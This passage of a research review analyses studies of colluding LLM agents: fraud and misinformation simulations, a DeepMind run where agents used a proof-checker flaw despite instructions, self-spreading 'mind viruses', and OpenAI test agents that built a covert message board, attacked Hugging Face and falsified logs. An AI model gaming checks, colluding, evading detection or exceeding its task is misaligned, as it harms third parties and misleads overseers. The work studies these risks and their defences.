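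2. **Reflect.** Every few time steps, each agent compares its actions with the changes that followed and writes up to five short lessons, such as which kinds of action to use more or less.
3. **Share.** The software adds these lessons to the agent's own later prompts and to those of its partners.

When Ren and colleagues removed the reflection step, the groups did significantly less harm and adapted less to their surroundings. In a separate comparison, the agents' false posts received fewer likes and reposts when agents kept their own lessons but received none from their partners. The paper presents this result only as curves over time, for runs with warning labels, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

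Members of the groups without shared lessons still saw the record of progress and knew who their partners were, so these groups were not a baseline with no shared information. Knowing one's partners may matter a great deal. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a political campaign with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. In one condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results together every five steps and agreed on a strategy.

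| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates (%) | 82 | 96 | 94 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Knowing who their teammates were was enough to make the agents support one another almost exclusively. This knowledge also accounted for about 60% of the rise in reposts by ordinary agents, and joint planning accounted for the rest. The split is approximate because each condition had only three runs.

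### Advice, labels and bans

Ren and colleagues tested three countermeasures. The first was advice in the ordinary agents' prompts to check sources and think critically. The second was a warning label, which the software attached halfway through the run to every post by a harmful agent. For the third, GPT-4 examined the recent behaviour of some accounts every ten steps, and the software banned those that GPT-4 judged harmful.

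Labels worked best, followed by bans and then advice. After the labels appeared, misinformation spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. The harmful agents reacted by writing many more new posts. After bans, the remaining harmful agents received a report on what their banned partners had done, and the detector then found a smaller share of them. A prompt had told these agents to avoid detection, so the result shows that they could adapt, but not that they would have done so unprompted.

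Labels are a traditional measure and they clearly reduced the harm, so Ren and colleagues go too far in concluding that traditional measures fail because the agents adapt. But the test made labels look more effective than they would be on a real site. The software identified harmful posts without error, and the label advised users not to like, share or comment. A language model is likely to treat that advice as an instruction, whereas a person can easily ignore it.

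The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. A detector that approved every account would have scored about 90%, because 90% of the accounts were harmless at the start. The share of harmful accounts that the detector found is therefore more informative than its accuracy, and that share declined as the agents adapted.

### One harmful agent or a hundred

According to the paper's introduction, adding one harmful agent reduced misinformation, while adding more than ten increased it significantly. The total amount of harmful activity was the same in each case, so a single agent acted much more often than each member of a large group. Ren and colleagues suggest that the recommendation system kept showing the single agent the kind of content it already preferred, so the agent promoted some false posts and neglected the rest.

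The evidence for a reduction is weak. The detailed results show only that likes, comments and reposts rise steadily as the number of harmful agents grows from one to 100, with smaller gains towards the end. Showing a reduction would require a comparison with no harmful agents, which those results leave out. The results support the narrower finding that many accounts do more harm than one equally active account. One likely reason is that a single account can like a post only once, while 100 accounts can make it look popular.

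### Fraud in private messages

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, November 2025) added private messages and money transfers to the same simulator. Its benchmark covers 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments, job offers, charities and romances. Ten harmful agents try to attract some of the 100 ordinary agents with public posts, win their trust in private and then ask them for money.

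The two measures are the share of ordinary agents that the group defrauds and the share of private conversations that end in a successful fraud. The table shows some of the models that played the harmful agents. Qwen-2.5-32B played all the ordinary agents.

| Harmful agents' model | Ordinary agents defrauded (%) | Successful conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 60.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without thinking | 17 | 76.5 |
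| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less persuasive in private than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but found more than twice as many victims. It was much more active in public, writing 1,548 comments compared with GPT-4o's 193, and the recommendation system favoured recent activity. Longer conversations also helped DeepSeek-R1, which succeeded in 10.8% of conversations limited to five rounds and 60.2% of those that could last 40.

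Ren and colleagues report that success at fraud correlates strongly with general capability, but their scores for 17 models and settings give a moderate correlation of about 0.5. o4-mini, the most capable model on their scale, defrauded only 6% of the ordinary agents. Refusals explain few of the low scores. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost always went along with the fraud.

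Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, also uses multi-agent fraud as its test of collusion. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts other risks into green, yellow and red zones but does not assign one to collusion, on the grounds that the size of this risk cannot be judged from a model's capability alone.

### What the private channel added

To measure the effect of collusion, Ren and colleagues ran the DeepSeek-R1 group again without the private channel its members had used to share information and plan. The share of ordinary agents defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of successful conversations fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. This is the clearest measure in either study of how much communication helps a harmful group, although the agents could still recognise one another's posts without the channel.

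The group's behaviour fits this result. In one example, a lead agent gave its partners roles that would make the story more believable. When DeepSeek-R1 agents worked together, 41% of the victims heard from at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3.

A gap of 24 victims out of 100 is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the study are unreliable. The paper reports in different places that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11%, 12% and 15% of the ordinary agents, apparently with the same set-up.

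The percentage of agents defrauded can also fall while the number of victims rises. Ten harmful agents defrauded 12% of 100 ordinary agents, 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500, or 12, 15 and 7 victims. Ren and colleagues see the falling percentage as evidence that a lower proportion of harmful agents reduces harm, but there were more victims among 200 ordinary agents than among 100.

### Defences against the fraud group

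The table shows how three defences worked against DeepSeek-V3.

| Defence | Ordinary agents defrauded (%) | Successful conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 45.8 |
| Warning labels | 10 | 50.0 |
| Bans | 3 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary agents warn one another | 2 | 12.5 |

The higher success rate in labelled conversations may mean very little, although Ren and colleagues call it a dangerous signal that the harmful agents had adapted. A rate of 45.8% matches 11 successes in 24 conversations, and one more success would raise it to 50%.

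Bans had a much larger effect. The monitor, another copy of DeepSeek-V3, caught about three quarters of the harmful agents without banning any ordinary ones. In a harder test, the surviving agents studied their banned partners' public actions. The monitor then detected about 75% of harmful agents, down from about 90%, and still banned no ordinary ones.

For the last defence, prompts encouraged ordinary agents to post warnings and message others after they noticed or fell for a fraud. The defence worked almost as well when only half of these agents took part. Sharing these experiences can protect other agents from the same fraud, much as harmful agents can help their partners by sharing what worked.

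### Hostile members inside a working team

The fraud group targets strangers, but a hostile agent can also belong to a team that is trying to do an ordinary job. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes this case. The benchmark has five teams of four agents, one each for law, finance, healthcare, education and news.

TAMAS contains 300 hostile cases, 50 for each of six kinds of attack. Three kinds come from outside the team: a harmful instruction in the user's request, a false claim of authority, and an instruction planted in material that the agents read. The other three involve hostile members of the team. One agent may sabotage the work, two may contradict each other to derail it, or two may collude on a harmful action. TAMAS also includes 100 harmless tasks to measure how useful the team is.

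Each hostile case has one of four outcomes: the team refuses at once (A), refuses partway through (B), never refuses but fails to carry out the attack (C), or carries it out (D). With each letter standing for the percentage of cases, the safety score for one kind of attack is:

safety = A + 0.5 × B − 0.5 × C − D

Kavathekar and colleagues rescale this to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the six kinds. They then combine it with usefulness, the share of the required tools that the team uses correctly on harmless tasks:

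combined score = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

This formula penalises a team that does well on only safety or only usefulness. GPT-4o agents under an orchestrator scored 36.5 for safety and 79.0 for usefulness, which gives a combined score of 50.0 instead of the plain average of 57.8.

False claims of authority succeeded in about 82% of cases in teams whose members chose who went next. Collusion succeeded far less often, in at most 16% of cases for 29 of 30 combinations of model and team structure. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B in a team whose members took fixed turns, where collusion succeeded in 34% of cases.

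Many attacks may have failed because the colluders coordinated badly, so these low rates do not show that the other team members resisted. An attack counted as successful only if both colluders carried out their part, and at least one did so in 10% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and team.

The safety score is also hard to interpret for collusion. A team gets a poor score of −50, on the original scale from −100 to 100, if the colluders never succeed but no agent refuses. By contrast, the highest combined score, 80.7, went to Llama-3.1-8B agents in one of the other set-ups, largely because they refused so often.

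Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a hostile agent that could argue for the harmful action but not take it. It failed with every model and team structure. The fraud agents did persuade others, but their private conversations could last for dozens of messages.

### The forecast of swarms that learn from their audience

In the *Science* policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) predict that harmful groups of this kind will operate on real platforms. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their language, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

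The learning that Schroeder and colleagues predict would extend the reflection step in the simulations. A swarm may publish many versions of a message, see which ones people respond to, and share those with all its accounts. They think it could run millions of such tests, far faster than a human team. They also worry about false consensus, in which many accounts that seem independent make an opinion look widely shared. People often adjust their views to match what others appear to believe.

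All of this is a forecast, and the article words it with "may" and "could". What it reports as already observed is more limited:

- Fabricated images or recordings appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
- Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments.
- A network of pro-Kremlin websites seems to exist mainly so that its articles end up in the training data of language models.

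None of these is a swarm by the article's own definition. Its best-measured example of an influence campaign, a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, predates language models. In that campaign, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed on such campaigns. That is plausible, but posting faster and more cheaply would not necessarily make the posts more convincing.

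Evidence from AI companies also points to gradual change. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that covert influence operations used language models mostly to speed up existing work and rarely for new kinds of attack. These reports can cover only misuse that the companies detect.

As a defence, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, which avoids having to judge whether each post is true. The misinformation simulation offers some support for this. When Ren and colleagues clustered all 1,000 agents by the lessons they had written, one cluster consisted mainly of harmful agents. But a real platform could not read an account's private lessons and would have to rely on public behaviour.

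### Language models as victims

The victims in these simulations are language models, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. In the fraud study, DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded 11% of the ordinary agents running on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of those running on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% of those running on DeepSeek-V3. The study does not indicate which of these models falls for fraud about as often as people do.

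In *Lying with Truths* (2026), colluding agents misled others by presenting true but unrelated facts in a suggestive order. Models with better reasoning were easier to fool, possibly because they were more inclined to look for a connection between the facts.

Larger simulations do not solve this problem. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the *Science* article, simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. It compares each campaign with a matching run without it. This isolates the campaign's effect inside the simulation, but the paper states that the result does not estimate persuasion in the real world. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) warns that estimates of influence may be unreliable until researchers validate them.

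The harmful agents also had instructions to do harm, so their results show how well they collude and how rarely they refuse, but not how likely agents are to start colluding by themselves. The price-fixing agents described earlier are better evidence of that, because their instructions mentioned only profit. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face is also better evidence, because about 700 agents took part without human direction, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

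Finally, the models in both collusion studies and TAMAS date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may plan a fraud better, refuse more often to take part, or recognise fraud more easily when playing the victims, and these changes would affect the results in different directions. The benefit of a private channel is more likely to hold for newer models than any single success rate, because the groups with and without the channel faced the same victims. But the channel can help only a little if the victims almost never send money, as when DeepSeek-V3 played them.

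## One hundred agents and a cheat that spread among them

The agents in the fraud simulations had instructions to do harm. In a Google DeepMind study, all 100 agents had instructions not to cheat, but 14 of them cheated after one found a way. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues posted the study on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak (2026).

### The rules of the conference

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate, not to test cheating. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core prompt, apart from a randomly chosen mathematical specialty. The prompt presented them as peers at a scientific conference. They had 71 problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The problems ranged from easy exercises to unsolved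 questions.

The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the software added the file to the library. Agents could also send complaints to what they believed were the conference organisers.

Each problem closed permanently once it was solved, so only the first agent to submit a proof that the checker accepted received credit. The prompt warned that the organisers would detect any attempt to get round the checks and give that submission "zero credit". In practice, only the checker enforced this warning.

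### Twenty-seven minutes

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems, about one every 92 seconds, and were reaching the harder ones. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs pass. It saved the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. Over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the other 34 problems with false proofs, one every 48 seconds.

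The cheat spread mostly through the library, as agents shared experience in the way the platform's designers had intended. Because the false proofs had passed the checker, the software filed them next to the real ones. Agents looking for good proof strategies opened these files, worked out the method and copied it into their own notes. Some later passed it on in messages as well.

The scoring rule made copying the cheat attractive. An honest proof begun at 12:15 that took more than 27 minutes would earn nothing, because another agent would already have closed the problem. The threatened penalty for a false proof was also zero credit for that submission. An agent that expected another to finish first therefore had little to lose by cheating, even if it believed the warning.

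The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and warned, complained or protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Notes from the agents that started cheating describe both pressures. One agent saw false proofs enter the library without any consequence and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to beat the cheaters with honest mathematics but started cheating after repeatedly losing problems to them.

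All four groups ran on the same model, so these differences must come from what each agent saw and when, its assigned specialty, or chance. A single honesty score for the model would hide these differences. The numbers in the table come from one run, but tbreak reports that the same split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in other independent runs.

### What the whistleblowers could do

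One discovery began when an agent could not understand some of the proofs in the library and asked prover-beta about them. According to extracts from *a case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* quoted by skybrian, prover-beta looked up the proofs and replied that they contained no mathematics to understand. It then filed complaints and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity.

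Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Several whistleblowers proposed repairs to the checker, as did some converts, who reported the flaw but also benefited from it.

None of this stopped the cheating, and nobody read the complaints until the run was over. As Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 472*, the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. By the time most of the unaware agents finished reasoning, no problems were left, and they either waited in a loop or quit.

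### Do visible channels help?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that the open channels also made resistance possible. Agents could detect the fraud because they could read the accepted files, and could organise because they could write to one another. The researchers contrast this with cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few objected. They also expect that repairs to checkers will never end, since agents can look for new flaws faster than people can fix them. Their proposed remedy draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The agents would need rules they could help set, ways to settle disputes, and penalties that grow with repeated offences.

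The run supports the claim about detection. Twenty-four agents identified the fraud and objected without being told to. The 62 unaware agents had access to the same library and board but were too busy with long proofs to look. Openness also contributed to the cheating, because the converts changed their minds after watching false proofs succeed. Prover-rho's public warning named the method, so it too could have taught a reader how to cheat.

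The Next Web infers that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. That is only partly convincing. An isolated prover-theta could still have cheated, but the converts would not have had its example to follow. The organisers could also have inspected the accepted files themselves, since human oversight needs a record that people read but does not require sharing it with every agent.

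DeepMind tested the proposed remedy in a second paper, posted on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports more than 200 simulations with the same 71 problems, in which most agents used Gemini 4 models. Without enforcement tools, 44% to 50% of the proofs were fraudulent, close to the 48% (34 of 71) in the first study. With the tools, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents. This is much better evidence for the institutional argument than the first run, where the whistleblowers could not enforce their objections.

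However, when a dishonest bloc made up about half of the group, it could take over the juries of peers and expel honest agents. For example, if each jury had five randomly drawn agents and decided by majority, dishonest agents would control about 2% of juries when they made up 14% of the group, and half of juries when they made up half of it. The remedy therefore works best before the cheat has spread to many agents. Independent juries and a designated police jury resisted takeover better.

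### A cheat as an epidemic

Whether a cheat spreads depends on how many other agents pick it up from each agent that adopts it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026), a paper prompted by the OpenAI agents' message board, uses the mathematics of epidemics to describe this. It separates three processes: an agent starts an unsafe behaviour by itself, other agents adopt it, and agents stop, either because they correct themselves or because someone isolates or resets them.

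In the simplest case, where all agents are alike:

new adopters per adopter = readers per hour × chance of adoption × active hours

Suppose six agents an hour read what a cheating agent writes, each reader has a 10% chance of adopting the method, and the cheating agent stays active for three hours. On average, it spreads the method to 6 × 0.10 × 3 = 1.8 agents. Each of those agents spreads it to another 1.8, so the fifth generation contains about 19 new adopters (1.8⁵).

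The critical value is 1. Halving any one of the number of readers, the chance of adoption or the active time lowers the result to 0.9. Each generation is then smaller than the last on average, and the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, including the first. A value above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. If adoptions in the first example happen at random, about 27% of outbreaks still die out, usually because the first few agents persuade no others.

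Starting a behaviour and spreading it are separate risks. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of inventing a cheat at each decision. If 100 agents each make 100 decisions, the chance that at least one invents it is 63%. Training that lowers the chance of invention delays the first case but does not change the spread figure of 1.8. Lowering that figure requires fewer readers, more resistance to the cheat or faster correction.

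The DeepMind run gives a rough idea of the chance of adoption. Apart from prover-theta, 37 agents knew about the cheat, and 13 of them (35%) used it. This figure differs from the chance per reading that the formula requires, because some agents saw many examples first and others may have found the flaw independently. The speed of the spread is also hard to explain if readers arrive one at a time. At the rates in the worked example, an agent would gain only 0.27 adopters in 27 minutes. A library, however, can show one file to every agent at once. The spread ended when the problems ran out, well before every agent had been exposed.

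### How far the evidence for the epidemic goes

Wu and colleagues tested two parts of their account separately. They first examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents to see whether supposedly separate runs could exchange information. In one coding-agent package, the default settings allowed this exchange, and turning off the receiver's network access blocked it.

Second, they measured whether agents would continue harmful work they had not started. Each of 20 scenarios, such as a software release or a refund, came in three versions: an ordinary task, a direct harmful request, and a history in which harmful work was already under way. In the third version, the agent's only new instruction was to continue. The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful action.

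| Model | Ordinary task (%) | Direct request (%) | Inherited work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

Good behaviour on ordinary tasks did not predict resistance to inherited work. Qwen3.8-27B provides little evidence for this, because it usually obeyed the direct request anyway. Each scenario was attempted once, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

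These percentages cannot directly replace the 10% in the formula. The researchers put the harmful history into the agent's own past, which probably influences it more than a message from a stranger would. They did not measure how often agents read one another's work or how quickly they recover, and they did not observe an outbreak. Their explanation is plausible and its parts have some support, but the DeepMind run is closer to a full example than anything in their own experiments.

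### When one example is not enough

The formula also assumes that each reading is equally likely to persuade an agent. In October, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* that this likelihood varies. They told an agent how many of its ten peers believed a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely the agent was to accept the forecast.

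The likelihood of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply past a threshold. Three expert peers were enough to make an agent more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast, but it took more than nine unreliable peers to do the same. Agents prompted to be highly sceptical never accepted the forecast.

If agents adopt a method only after three peers have done so, a single cheating agent converts no others and the formula gives zero, but three cheating agents whose work is read by the same others could start an outbreak. The DeepMind agents that took up the cheat fit this pattern, since they gave in after seeing repeated successes, though the shrinking supply of problems gave them another reason.

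Beliefs spread more easily in tightly clustered networks because several of an agent's neighbours could support the same claim. In groups of 30 agents with the same number of connections, an average of 67% ended up as believers in clustered networks, compared with 43% in nearly random ones. Once everyone agreed, the belief survived even after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had promoted it. If cheating spreads the same way, stopping the first agent to cheat will not be enough once the others have joined in. But the experiments used only two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, and the agents had nothing to gain from believing a forecast.

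### Mind viruses and a short warning

Some messages include an instruction to pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to spread it. The researchers had a language model rewrite such ideas repeatedly, kept the versions that spread best, and tested them.

One setting was a team of six coding agents. The researchers gave one agent an idea and allowed it only to send direct messages. They counted a teammate as infected if its memory file contained a clear argument for the idea at the end. Concern for whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, some of which left their coding task to design software for translating whale sounds. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude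 Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. All the ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate and relied on it to pass them on.

The second setting was a chain of meetings. In each, two agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some ideas lasted for ten meetings in a row, but their content often changed. A call for AI rights became a general promise to treat the next agent as real, and a belief in American dominance became an interest in the computer's operating system.

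The researchers also tested instructions to take an action, such as saving an advertisement or deleting a user's files. If an agent passes on an instruction in a share p of its meetings, the instruction tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others. This is again the epidemic threshold. Agents that had stored the instruction in a file their software loaded at every start passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough for it to spread. Those that had stored it elsewhere passed it on 17% of the time and would need about six.

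In these tests, a short paragraph in the system prompt warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. The warning worked even when the researchers refined new versions of the ideas to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files. Having a task also helped, mostly because busy agents forgot to pass the idea on. In a simulated social network, none of the ideas spread through posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such ideas on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but no sign that any had spread widely.

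*Mind Viruses* concludes that mind viruses are a real but limited risk, which seems right for messages that openly instruct agents to copy them. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly resisted those instructions, often because it recognised self-copying as unsafe, yet agents running on the same model copied prover-theta's method in the DeepMind case. The cheat did not need such instructions to spread, because the library shared it automatically and agents earned credit for using it. These agents also had a warning in their prompt, but it threatened a punishment that they could see was not happening, whereas the warning against mind viruses described a danger that agents could recognise for themselves and gained nothing by ignoring.

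### Who observes whom

The DeepMind library showed every agent's accepted work to every other agent. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, November 2026) tested when this kind of visibility helps a group. Ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B played six games of 20 rounds each, in 1,080 runs. The agents could not send messages. By default, each knew its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers added up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past choices. With all 90 links, every agent could see the past choices of every other agent.

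In one game, each of ten agents has 20 units and can put any number of them into a common pool, which is multiplied by five and shared equally. Each unit contributed returns half a unit to every agent, so the contributor loses half a unit while the group as a whole gains four. If all ten contribute everything, each ends up with 100 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

These agents did best when they could not see one another's choices. With more links, they mainly copied low contributions. More links also worsened results in a game about avoiding a crowded bar, where agents that react to the same information tend to make the same choice. When individual and group interests broadly agreed, more links helped or made no clear difference.

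More links tended to lower results in all three games with a conflict of interest and in none of the other three, but this exact split would occur by chance one time in 20, so the pattern is not certain. The evidence within most of the individual games is stronger, though it comes from one small model, and agents built on another model might copy generous contributions instead.

Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. The arrangement made little difference when the agents' interests agreed, but when their interests conflicted, two clusters joined by a single bridge did worst, scoring 13% to 33% below the best arrangement. The researchers suggest that bad habits became fixed inside each cluster because little information arrived from outside. This is compatible with Banerjee and Moghaddas's finding that clusters reinforce beliefs, and it is a reason not to divide a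 large group into nearly closed teams as a simple way to contain a cheat.

The agents in these games could copy what they saw but could not report it, so the experiment leaves out the main benefit that Paglieri and colleagues claim for open channels. But it helps explain how the DeepMind library could be useful for the first hour and harmful afterwards. Copying a successful method helped both the agent and the group while the checker accepted only real proofs, but helped only the agent after prover-theta's discovery. Delaying each accepted file by an hour would have kept the false proofs out of the library for all 27 minutes, but it would also have delayed the sharing of the 37 real ones, and agents could still have shared the method in messages.

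## The OpenAI agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face

The DeepMind agents could share a cheat because the organisers had given them a board and a library. OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a server they all used. By 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

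Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events from the board and the agents' recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

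### An impossible test and a shared server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. The instructions ruled out any other method. By one estimate, the known flaw cannot lead to the flag in 30% to 40% of the programs, a defect the benchmark's developers did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

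From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. It gave them no way to contact one another, but they all installed software from the same server and could see traces of one another's activity there. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

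Agents had already used this service to leave messages. In May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI reports that staff investigating a security alert on 27 June found agents using the server as a message board but advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the following evening.

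### From one request to assigned work

On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents could read what it wrote on the server, so it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. One of the agents reasoned that they had "found other agents".

Within an hour of the requests, one agent posted that anyone could probably work out the flags from public information, and another later confirmed it. That gave every agent the right answer to its task. But the agents had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a second check would fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent the next days looking for ways to trick the check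 they expected.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The successor became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. It acted much like an orchestrator, but nobody had appointed it, and most assignments came from other agents.

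The table shows what the agents sent between 7 and 13 July, counting each file once.

| Type of message | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 49.6 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 25.5 |
| Results | 6,716 | 8.9 |
| Files | 5,161 | 6.8 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 | 5.0 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4.1 |

Software could sort the messages because the agents labelled them. Many began with a word such as "ask", "answer", "offer" or "veto", which served the same purpose as KQML's performatives, although nobody had given the agents a format. The agents also created mailboxes when the main list grew too long. The first mailbox never received a message, but another agent had the same idea five hours later and others copied it. One mailbox reached 124 entries.

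On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. Nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. As with A2A's signed cards, a signature could show who sent a message but not whether its contents were true.

The agents' rules for shared work had mixed success. A "hold" asked others to leave something alone, and a "veto" blocked a proposal. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Nobody could enforce the rules, and one agent complained that another kept blocking its work despite requests to pause.

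### One success and hundreds of followers

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers. A second agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Over those days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems and falsified some records of their own actions.

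Wijk and colleagues calculated the 90% figure for 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of these may have taken part only briefly. The share was lower among all agents on the board over the whole period, at about 58%, presumably because many runs ended before the attack began or started after it had faded.

Wijk and colleagues had a model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 had an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. If these labels are roughly right, far more agents joined because of the posted success than because of the coordinators' orders. The cheat in DeepMind's library spread in a similar way.

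Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the runs stopped at the same moment, including those of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply afterwards. Losing the coordinators may have contributed, but so many other agents stopped with them that it's unclear from this incident how much the group depended on its leaders. The attack had also produced no useful information about the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

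### Doubts and refusals

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and that it had seen "peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitating agent treated this message as authorisation, although the sender had no more authority than the agent itself.

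OpenAI quotes agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and stayed out of it. It also reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied, but both continued to accept the wider attack.

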